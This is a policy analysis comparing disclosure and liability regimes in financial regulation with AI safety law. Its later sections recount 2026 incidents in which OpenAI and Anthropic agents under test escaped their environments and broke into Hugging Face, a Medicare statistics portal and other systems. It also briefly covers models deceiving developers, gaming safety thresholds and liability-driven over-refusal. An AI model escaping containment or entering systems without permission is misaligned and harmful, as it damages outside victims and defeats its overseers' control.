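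## What does the record of financial regulation show?

Research on product liability offers little evidence about documentation rules, but governments have used both approaches to regulate finance. Listed American companies have had to publish regular accounts since the 1930s. Lawmakers later required executives to certify those accounts and allowed banks to measure their own risks. At various times, they also held rating agencies, bank owners and bank managers liable for mistakes.

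### Disclosure to shareholders

Until 1964, companies whose shares traded through dealers rather than on an exchange had no federal duty to publish regular accounts. The Securities Acts Amendments of that year extended the duty to the larger of these companies. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the shares of the newly covered companies with those of similar exchange-listed companies, which already had to disclose.

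Between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained 11.5% to 22.1% more than the comparison group. They gained about 3.5% in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply. Other news could have moved the shares over the longer period, so the 3.5% gain is the more reliable sign that investors valued disclosure. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that disclosure makes managers focus on shareholders' returns, but they can't tell how much of the gain came at the expense of company insiders.

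As in the earlier containment example, a developer can save its shareholders money by skipping a precaution whose benefits to society exceed its cost. If disclosure made managers more loyal to shareholders who cared only about returns, it could therefore make other people less safe.

Securities disclosure is also backed by liability for false statements, so it is not a pure documentation regime. Before selling securities to the public, a company files a registration statement. If that document contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that it was careless. For false statements elsewhere, including in annual reports, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Greenstone and colleagues therefore measured the value of disclosure by companies that had strong legal reasons to be honest.

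AI safety frameworks have weaker legal backing, because the state acts forbid misleading statements but don't give injured people a right to sue. Investors might sue a developer that hid a safety problem, but their damages would depend on how far the share price fell, however many people the problem injured. Those damages could reach billions even if it hurt nobody, and would be zero if the price didn't move.

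### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Disclosure to investors can also protect other people, such as miners. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must now list serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. When inspectors find an imminent danger, most of these companies must also file a separate notice within four business days.

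The federal mine-safety agency had posted all of this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, so the law tested whether it matters where a record appears.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to 151 SEC-registered companies with other American mines from 2002 to 2013. After the disclosure law took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the affected mines, relative to the other mines. But output per hour in the affected coal mines also fell by 7.1%, which added labor costs worth about 0.9% of revenue.

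Listed and private companies responded alike when Congress tightened the safety rules for every mine in 2006, after similar accidents. This suggests that public anger after the disaster did not affect listed companies more than private ones. Minor citations, which don't have to appear in financial reports, fell as well. They would probably have risen if inspectors had gone easier on companies by recording serious violations as minor ones.

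Christensen and colleagues think investors' reactions explain part of the improvement. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after it filed an imminent-danger notice. The statistical evidence for that fall is fairly weak, but before 2010, when imminent-danger orders were posted only on the agency's website, they had no visible effect on share prices. Mutual funds also cut their holdings after these notices, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Managers may also have responded to embarrassment, since top executives now had to sign off on their safety records every quarter.

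This result is the most encouraging one for supporters of transparency rules, but it depended on a strong safety regulator. Government inspectors visit each underground mine at least four times a year, check it against detailed standards, and can fine the owner or close the mine. In 2011 the regulator imposed more than $152 million in fines. Investors could therefore treat a bad safety record as a sign of future costs, which brought their interests closer to the miners'.

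By contrast, no American inspector regularly tests frontier models against a common standard. An AI law modelled on the mining law would require each developer to list in its annual report the failures an independent inspector had found. But it wouldn't cover developers that don't file financial reports.

### Internal controls and executive certification

Accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each financial report, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years if they willfully certify a false one. Under section 404, managers must also assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people approve every large payment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must check those controls too.

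An SEC survey published in 2009 found that companies subject to the auditor's check had spent an average of $2.87 million a year complying with section 404 before regulators simplified the rules in 2007, and $2.33 million afterward. The later figure would be about 0.5% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 0.01% for one with $20 billion. This difference supports limiting AI audits to large developers.

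Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares similar companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, which was one of the law's aims, but they paid much more for their audits. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies.

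Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies. They found that the quality of financial reporting had apparently improved since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but found only weak evidence that the act caused the improvement. The act covered almost every listed company at about the same time, so researchers had few good comparison groups.

Executive certification has a mixed record as well. In June 2002, shortly before the act, the SEC ordered the leaders of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted. Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares rose by 0.3% to 0.6% on certification. She suggested that certification is worth more at banks because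 outsiders find them hard to understand. If so, it might also help at AI developers, which are at least as hard for outsiders to understand.

The first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him. His signature was not enough to convict him, because prosecutors also had to prove that he knew the accounts were false, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. In 2009, a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof was lower, ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

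A developer's chief executive could make a similar defense after certifying that the company had followed its safety framework. Certification would work better if the law also required the executive to make reasonable checks before signing, because ignorance would then be a weaker excuse.

Accountants also have detailed standards to check a company's figures against, which AI auditors still lack. Even excellent controls over financial reporting don't limit how much risk a company takes. Lehman Brothers' auditor approved its controls for 2007, and the bank collapsed in September 2008.

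### Banks that calculated their own risk

The closest financial parallel to an AI safety framework is the system that lets large banks use their own models to decide how much capital they need. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Shareholders usually want a bank to hold less of it than the public would, because they keep the profits from extra lending while others bear part of the cost if the bank fails.

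Under the older international rules, a bank had to hold the same capital for every ordinary business loan of a given size, however risky the borrower. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who pay more interest. The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and hold less capital when the estimate was lower.

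Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the German central bank's loan records. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, the 45 that chose to use their own models made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a single bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old.

This gave Behn and colleagues an unusually clean comparison between estimates for the same firm in the same year, only some of which affected a bank's capital requirement. Both kinds of estimate predicted the same event, so they should have been similar, but those that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

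The low estimates were also wrong. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Banks that were short of capital, and so had more to gain, underestimated by more. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models indicated.

The banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates, since an old loan's estimate hardly changed when it moved to the new system. By 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a bank might lend more to firms that its model happened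 to rate too favorably.

AI safety frameworks create a similar temptation. A developer typically promises stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The developer also helps choose the tests and the threshold, and it saves money if the result falls just below that threshold. It could get such a result without falsifying anything, by choosing a test that its model does badly on or by no longer looking for better ways to draw out the dangerous capability.

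German supervisors were in a much stronger position than American AI regulators are. They approved each model in advance, required evidence that the bank had used it for at least three years, and could compare the model's predictions with actual defaults. No US state has to approve a safety framework. Companies default every year, so a bank's errors eventually show up in the figures, but a developer's estimate that its model is unlikely to help a terrorist could be wrong for years without anyone finding out.

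One reply is that uniform rules have drawbacks too, as in Shavell's model. Under Basel II, banks that adopted their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and some of that lending was probably useful. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the benefits of Basel II outweighed the harms.

A compromise is to let companies assess themselves but limit how much they can gain by it. Under later Basel rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would produce. An AI law could likewise require a few tests and safeguards regardless of what a developer concludes under its own framework. This would turn part of the framework into a safety standard.

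### Rating agencies after liability increased

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later defaulted. The companies that sell the securities usually pay for the ratings, which gives agencies a reason to be generous.

Courts had often treated credit ratings as opinions under the First Amendment, so investors had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The Dodd-Frank Act made it easier for investors to get a suit past a motion to dismiss by letting them allege that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies. Both changes took effect in July 2010.

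Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined 26,625 rating announcements for American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. After adjusting for the companies' finances and market conditions, they found that the odds of a bond receiving a "junk" rating (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Prices also moved less when agencies downgraded a bond, which suggests that investors gave less weight to bad news from the agencies.

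| Measure, without adjustment | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that were false warnings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 1.02% | 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 2.46% | 1.25% |

False warnings became less common overall, as the table's first row shows, because the economy recovered and fewer companies looked weak. The claim that ratings got worse therefore depends on how well Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for the recovery. They had no comparison group of agencies exempt from the new law, but they found larger effects in industries where Moody's and Standard & Poor's faced less competition from Fitch, a smaller rival, and so had more future profit to protect.

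The paper's definition of a false warning is also harsh. An agency that correctly gives each of 100 bonds a 5% chance of defaulting may rate them all as junk, and about 95 will then count as false warnings. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, either before or after the act, so the new liability had no dangerous errors of that kind to prevent.

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, reached a more favorable conclusion. He found that corporate ratings did not get worse during or after the crisis, and most of his tests suggest that they improved afterward, which fits the idea that agencies responded to criticism and regulatory pressure. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022) reports that agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, mainly in industries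 with a high risk of lawsuits. Greater liability therefore seems to have made agencies more cautious, while its effect on accuracy is still in dispute.

Investors sue over credit ratings that were too high, but rarely over ones that were too low. AI developers face a similar imbalance. The family of a user who dies may sue, but a user whose chatbot refuses to explain a drug's side effects probably won't. More liability should therefore lead to more refusals, including some harmful ones. The added refusals could still be worthwhile for information about biological weapons, where one mistaken answer could do far more damage than many mistaken refusals.

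### When the agencies refused to cooperate

Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act shows how a company can avoid liability altogether. For years, an SEC rule had let companies quote credit ratings in registration statements without making the rating agencies liable as experts. Congress repealed the rule, effective 22 July 2010. After that, a company needed the agency's consent to quote a rating, and an agency that consented could be liable to investors if the rating was misleading.

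The agencies refused to let sellers include their ratings. But SEC rules required a company selling securities backed by assets such as car loans to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, as the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010) explains. Sellers needed the ratings to attract buyers, so they could not leave them out either. The refusal derailed a sale by Ford's finance company, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*.

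On the day the repeal took effect, Cross (2010) announced in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that the SEC would let sellers leave out the ratings for six months. The SEC extended this relief indefinitely in November, according to Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter*. American Banker's *SEC Extends No Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* reports a trade group's claim that the whole public market for asset-backed securities would otherwise have closed in January.

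The relief was still in place in January 2022, when ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). The liability Congress had created never had any practical effect for these securities. The SEC had good reason to fear a frozen market so soon after a financial crisis. But because it gave in at once, nobody found out whether the agencies would eventually have agreed, perhaps for a higher fee.

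The agencies could escape liability because it depended on a step they were free to refuse. The outside evaluators who test AI models are in a similar position. If a law made them liable for every danger they missed, they might refuse to let developers publish their findings, or stop testing the most dangerous models. To escape liability for releasing a model in the same way, a developer would have to give up the release. But if hospitals and banks already depended on the model, threatening to withdraw it might work as well as the agencies' refusal did. Legislators would have more bargaining power if they settled the rules before that happened.

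### Bankers who could lose their own money

Liability may change behavior more when it reaches the people who make the decisions. Until the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had "double liability". If a bank failed, someone who owned shares with a face value of $1,000 could lose the shares and owe the bank's creditors up to another $1,000.

Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that state banks took less risk where shareholders had double liability, but that this benefit disappeared during widespread financial distress. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, by Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, found a benefit even during the Great Depression. Among about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighboring states, the rate of distress was 29% higher for those whose shareholders had only ordinary limited liability. Comparing neighboring states makes it less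 likely that local economic conditions explain the difference, so this study is probably the better guide.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880, shows the effect on managers even more clearly. A husband's creditors could traditionally take much of the property his wife brought to the marriage. New state laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts at stake because they had married in different years.

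Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep renewing bad loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was strongest when the manager's wife was rich, as one would expect if bankers had been careful because their family wealth was at risk.

Bank failures were common enough for a banker to take that threat seriously, but an AI catastrophe might seem much more remote. Suppose an executive worth $100 million would lose everything if the company's models caused a catastrophe, and the chance of that is 0.1% a year. A precaution that halves the chance saves the executive an average of $50,000 a year, which could easily be less than the bonus for an earlier launch. Personal liability would be more effective if it applied to more frequent events,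 such as a skipped safety test.

### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

Since March 2016, British law has required every bank to name the senior manager responsible for each important part of its business and to give regulators a written statement of that person's duties. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

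By April 2023 the regulators had fined only two senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not checking carefully enough whether the main supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system. The move had locked many customers out of their accounts, and TSB itself had paid a fine of £48.65 million.

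Two fines in seven years is few for a regime that covers every British bank. Managers might have become more careful, or the regulators might have found cases hard to prove. In a 2020 review by one of the regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behavior. But firms have a reason to give their regulator that answer, and there is no good comparison group to test it against.

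The TSB case resembles the earlier example of a manager who skips a deletion test to meet a launch date. Under a similar AI law, the developer would have to name an executive responsible for pre-release testing. A regulator could then act against that executive even if no hospital had lost any files. Illinois's penalties, by contrast, fall only on the company.

A personal fine can matter even when it is tiny compared with the company's revenue, but many AI executives are rich enough to ignore one of £81,620. A ban from running an AI company would be harder to ignore. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley holding senior jobs in finance, because he had let Barclays send a regulator a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A similar power would give AI executives a personal reason to make sure that what they tell a regulator is true, though it would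 do less to prevent vague safety frameworks.

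## Who can enforce each approach, and how quickly?

British regulators have supervised banks for decades and employ thousands of people, yet they fined only two senior managers in seven years. The offices that enforce AI documentation rules are newer and far smaller. An injured person can enforce liability without such an office, but must identify the developer and find a lawyer willing to take the case.

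### The European AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office, whose tasks include supervising general-purpose models, in January 2024. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the office employed 140 people, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes the two most relevant units. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other studies how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models. Together they employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

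That would bring the two units to about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A staff of 71 may be enough to question a handful of frontier developers about their documents. Testing the models independently takes specialists, and the developers can pay them far more than the Office can.

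Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose the fines described earlier. Until then, it relied on companies' cooperation. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

The office first used these powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent formal requests about security, outside evaluations and monitoring to developers of some of the most advanced models. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The duty to publish a summary had begun a year earlier, although companies have until August 2027 for their older models. Many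 companies evidently delayed complying while nobody could penalise them.

### American agencies

Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports and risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office can't penalise developers, and only the attorney general can sue for a penalty (The National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The attorney general's lawyers also handle consumer fraud, antitrust and criminal appeals, so an AI case competes with many others for their time. But they can subpoena a company's documents before deciding whether to sue, which a private plaintiff generally can't do.

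New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027, so the office has no enforcement record yet. The department already inspects the computer security of banks and insurers. That experience should help it with questions about stolen model weights, but less with judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

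No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has to rely on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It must first obtain an order and then show that the company broke it. Facebook agreed to such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion for violating it in 2019.

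### What a private suit costs

Most injured people can't afford to pay a lawyer by the hour, so their lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, a share of the award (often about a third) that they collect only if they win. The lawyer normally also pays for expert witnesses during the case and gets that money back only from an award.

Suppose a lawyer thinks the $1.7 million claim by the furniture wholesaler whose network an escaped agent broke into has an even chance of success, and expects to spend $400,000 on experts. The lawyer would earn about $567,000 if the wholesaler wins and lose the $400,000 if it doesn't. That is an average gain of about $83,000 for what could be several years of work, so many lawyers would decline the case. If the court allowed only the $200,000 cost of restoring the records, the award would not cover the experts' fees.

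The patient in the hospital example could claim much more for a lasting injury, so she would find a lawyer more easily. Contingency fees therefore help people with severe injuries more than people with moderate losses, however careless the developer was.

Plaintiffs with similar claims can share expenses. If all 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco shared $400,000 of expert work, each plaintiff would pay about $12,000. Advocacy groups also bring cases that ordinary lawyers might refuse. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains a request for a jury trial and seven claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman, including strict product liability and negligence.

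A private plaintiff's greatest power is discovery, which lets the plaintiff demand documents and question executives under oath. A judge can punish a company that withholds evidence. But frontier developers keep enormous amounts of data. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes for possible incidents using around 7,000 specialised chips, which costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. No private plaintiff could repeat that search, and an attorney general would struggle to. Both would largely depend on the developer to find the relevant records.

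Discovery doesn't always inform the public. Judges often let companies keep documents confidential before trial, and most cases settle. A plaintiff with medical bills has good reason to accept secrecy in return for a larger payment. A state can refuse secrecy, as Minnesota did in its 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies, which required them to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public.

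Private suits are also slow. The Garcia case took seven months to reach the ruling that let the product liability claims proceed. Adam Raine's parents were still waiting for a ruling on the merits after 15 months.

A wealthy defendant can prolong a case much further by appealing. In 1994, five years after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, an Alaska jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon. The Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008. Appealing saved Exxon most of the money, while the fishermen and other plaintiffs waited 19 years from the spill for a final decision.

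The judges and jurors in these cases are usually not technical experts. A judge may know nothing about AI when a case begins, yet has to choose between paid witnesses' accounts. Coordinating the suits also helps with this, because the San Francisco judge who hears all 33 has more reason and time to learn how a chatbot works.

### Pressure on the enforcers

An agency can come to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, may hope to work for them later, and answer to politicians who want the industry's investment.

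California has a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway. California elects its attorney general, so the office also has a motive to sue unpopular companies, which could lead to weak cases as well as good ones.

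At the federal level, President Trump has said he would "only encourage AI" and leave law enforcement agencies to "rein things in" if necessary. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes the FTC under chair Andrew Ferguson as aligned with Trump's priorities and mostly less aggressive toward business. But Ferguson has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and the FTC is investigating several of them. It is not yet clear whether political pressure will weaken the outcome of these investigations.

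Developers also influence the rules. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal is sensible, but it would also suit a company that has already paid for such monitoring if some competitors have not.

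Private plaintiffs are harder to capture than regulators because there are many of them and they don't depend on the industry for budgets or jobs. But a developer can pay them to settle, and it can ask a legislature to limit everyone's right to sue.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered other organisations' systems without permission. These included Hugging Face's systems, where the agents reached five customer datasets, and a portal holding non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agents reached no personal health records in Australia. The incidents are an early test of how well different legal regimes produce information, penalties and compensation.

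| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered the system | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned its agents were responsible | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July at the latest | 10 September |
| OpenAI told public authorities | European Commission, before 21 July announcement | Same email, 10 September |
| The public learned of it | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |
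| Main official response | California sued on 16 November | Parliamentary hearing on 6 October |

OpenAI made its announcement about the Hugging Face attack one day after linking its agents to it, according to the company's technical report and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and made it public, so investigators might have identified OpenAI without the announcement.

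The Medicare incident better shows what a developer does when the victim has noticed nothing. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing its training records after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company then emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australia's parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the email.

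According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon also said that staff saw the intrusion as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts instead of ministers. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. When an agent got into a system in New South Wales shortly before the hearing, the company alerted the state government within 48 hours. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

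Public embarrassment probably explains much of this improvement, since the company changed its practice before Australia introduced any new reporting law. The improvement also suggests that the earlier delay was avoidable. But without a legal duty to report, future victims still depend on the developer to decide whether an incident is worth reporting.

### Which reporting duties applied

No American documentation law clearly required OpenAI to report either incident. New York's and Illinois's acts were not yet in force. California's act was in force, but most of its reporting categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

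The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California could argue that the Hugging Face attack qualified, because many agents escaped a test environment and worked together to attack an outside company. OpenAI could reply that escaping a test environment isn't the same as deceiving the developer.

If the duty applied, the 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent a report to the Office of Emergency Services, and outsiders can't find out through a public-records request because SB 53 exempts these reports. The office must publish a yearly summary from January 2027, but it will be anonymised.

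The Medicare intrusion fits SB 53 even less well, because it exposed only statistics. The act also requires developers to report incidents to the state, not to the victims. General data-breach laws mostly require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That gave European officials a small head start. The companies may have told the Commission first because they thought the AI Act's reporting duty applied, or because they wanted to keep a new regulator's goodwill.

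A reporting deadline also does little good if it starts only when the company discovers an incident. Even a 24-hour deadline would not have produced a report about Medicare before August. In such cases, OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models during training would help more than a shorter deadline, because it would make early discovery more likely.

### The European and federal inquiries

The Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Anthropic's Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission at first declined to name the companies it had asked.

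Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the Commission's information request an investigation of both companies. That may overstate what has happened, because an information request is an early step before formal proceedings. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the AI Act and imposed no sanction.

The Commission may not have jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official said that the act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

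This reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped agent can harm people who have no connection with the test. It is harder to defend legally, because a company that accidentally lets an agent escape has not offered a product to anyone. That argument would be weaker for any model OpenAI was already selling in Europe. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenged the Commission, the courts could take years to settle the question.

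The FTC's investigation is also at an early stage. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened it in the summer. The agency took its first steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, but at the end of September it was still only planning to send formal demands for information and seek testimony from executives. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations. The FTC normally investigates in confidence, so its silence doesn't show whether it has been active.

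In September, Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senate committees can compel documents and testimony, but they can't fine a developer or award damages. Hearings can still produce useful information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

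Australia's inquiry produced an apology and a detailed public account of the delay, although Altman declined to attend. By the time of the hearing, the government had set up a taskforce to investigate and was reviewing whether the Medicare intrusion had broken Australian law. It was also considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

### California's suit

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI first announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, he filed a suit centered on that attack. Tom's Hardware's *California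 subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida had already asked a court to limit OpenAI's work on new models.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It also says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

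OpenAI and California disagree about how open the company has been with the state. After receiving the subpoena, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the Hugging Face incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta alleges that the company provided "just a smattering" of public information, plus blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, the subpoena alone was a weak tool against a well-funded company. Now that the state has sued, it can also use discovery and ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce more.

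According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may be able to explain the gap, for example by showing that the other incidents were trivial. If it can't, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the incidents.

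SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months when Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, but the claims Xinhua describes rest on older, more general laws. The state claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance. A breach of SB 53 could count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 might help the state prove its case.

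The penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000. The court could instead count each misleading statement to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

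### Who has paid, and who might receive money

OpenAI spends more on its internal review every two days than the $1 million maximum penalty for an SB 53 violation. It was already paying for that review before any court had ruled against the company. Reputation, fear of stricter rules and the prospect of lawsuits could all have influenced this spending, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered.

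The official proceedings offer the victims little money. European fines go to public budgets, California's civil penalties would go to public funds, and parliamentary hearings don't award compensation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly, but refunds would do little for Hugging Face, which never paid OpenAI that money.

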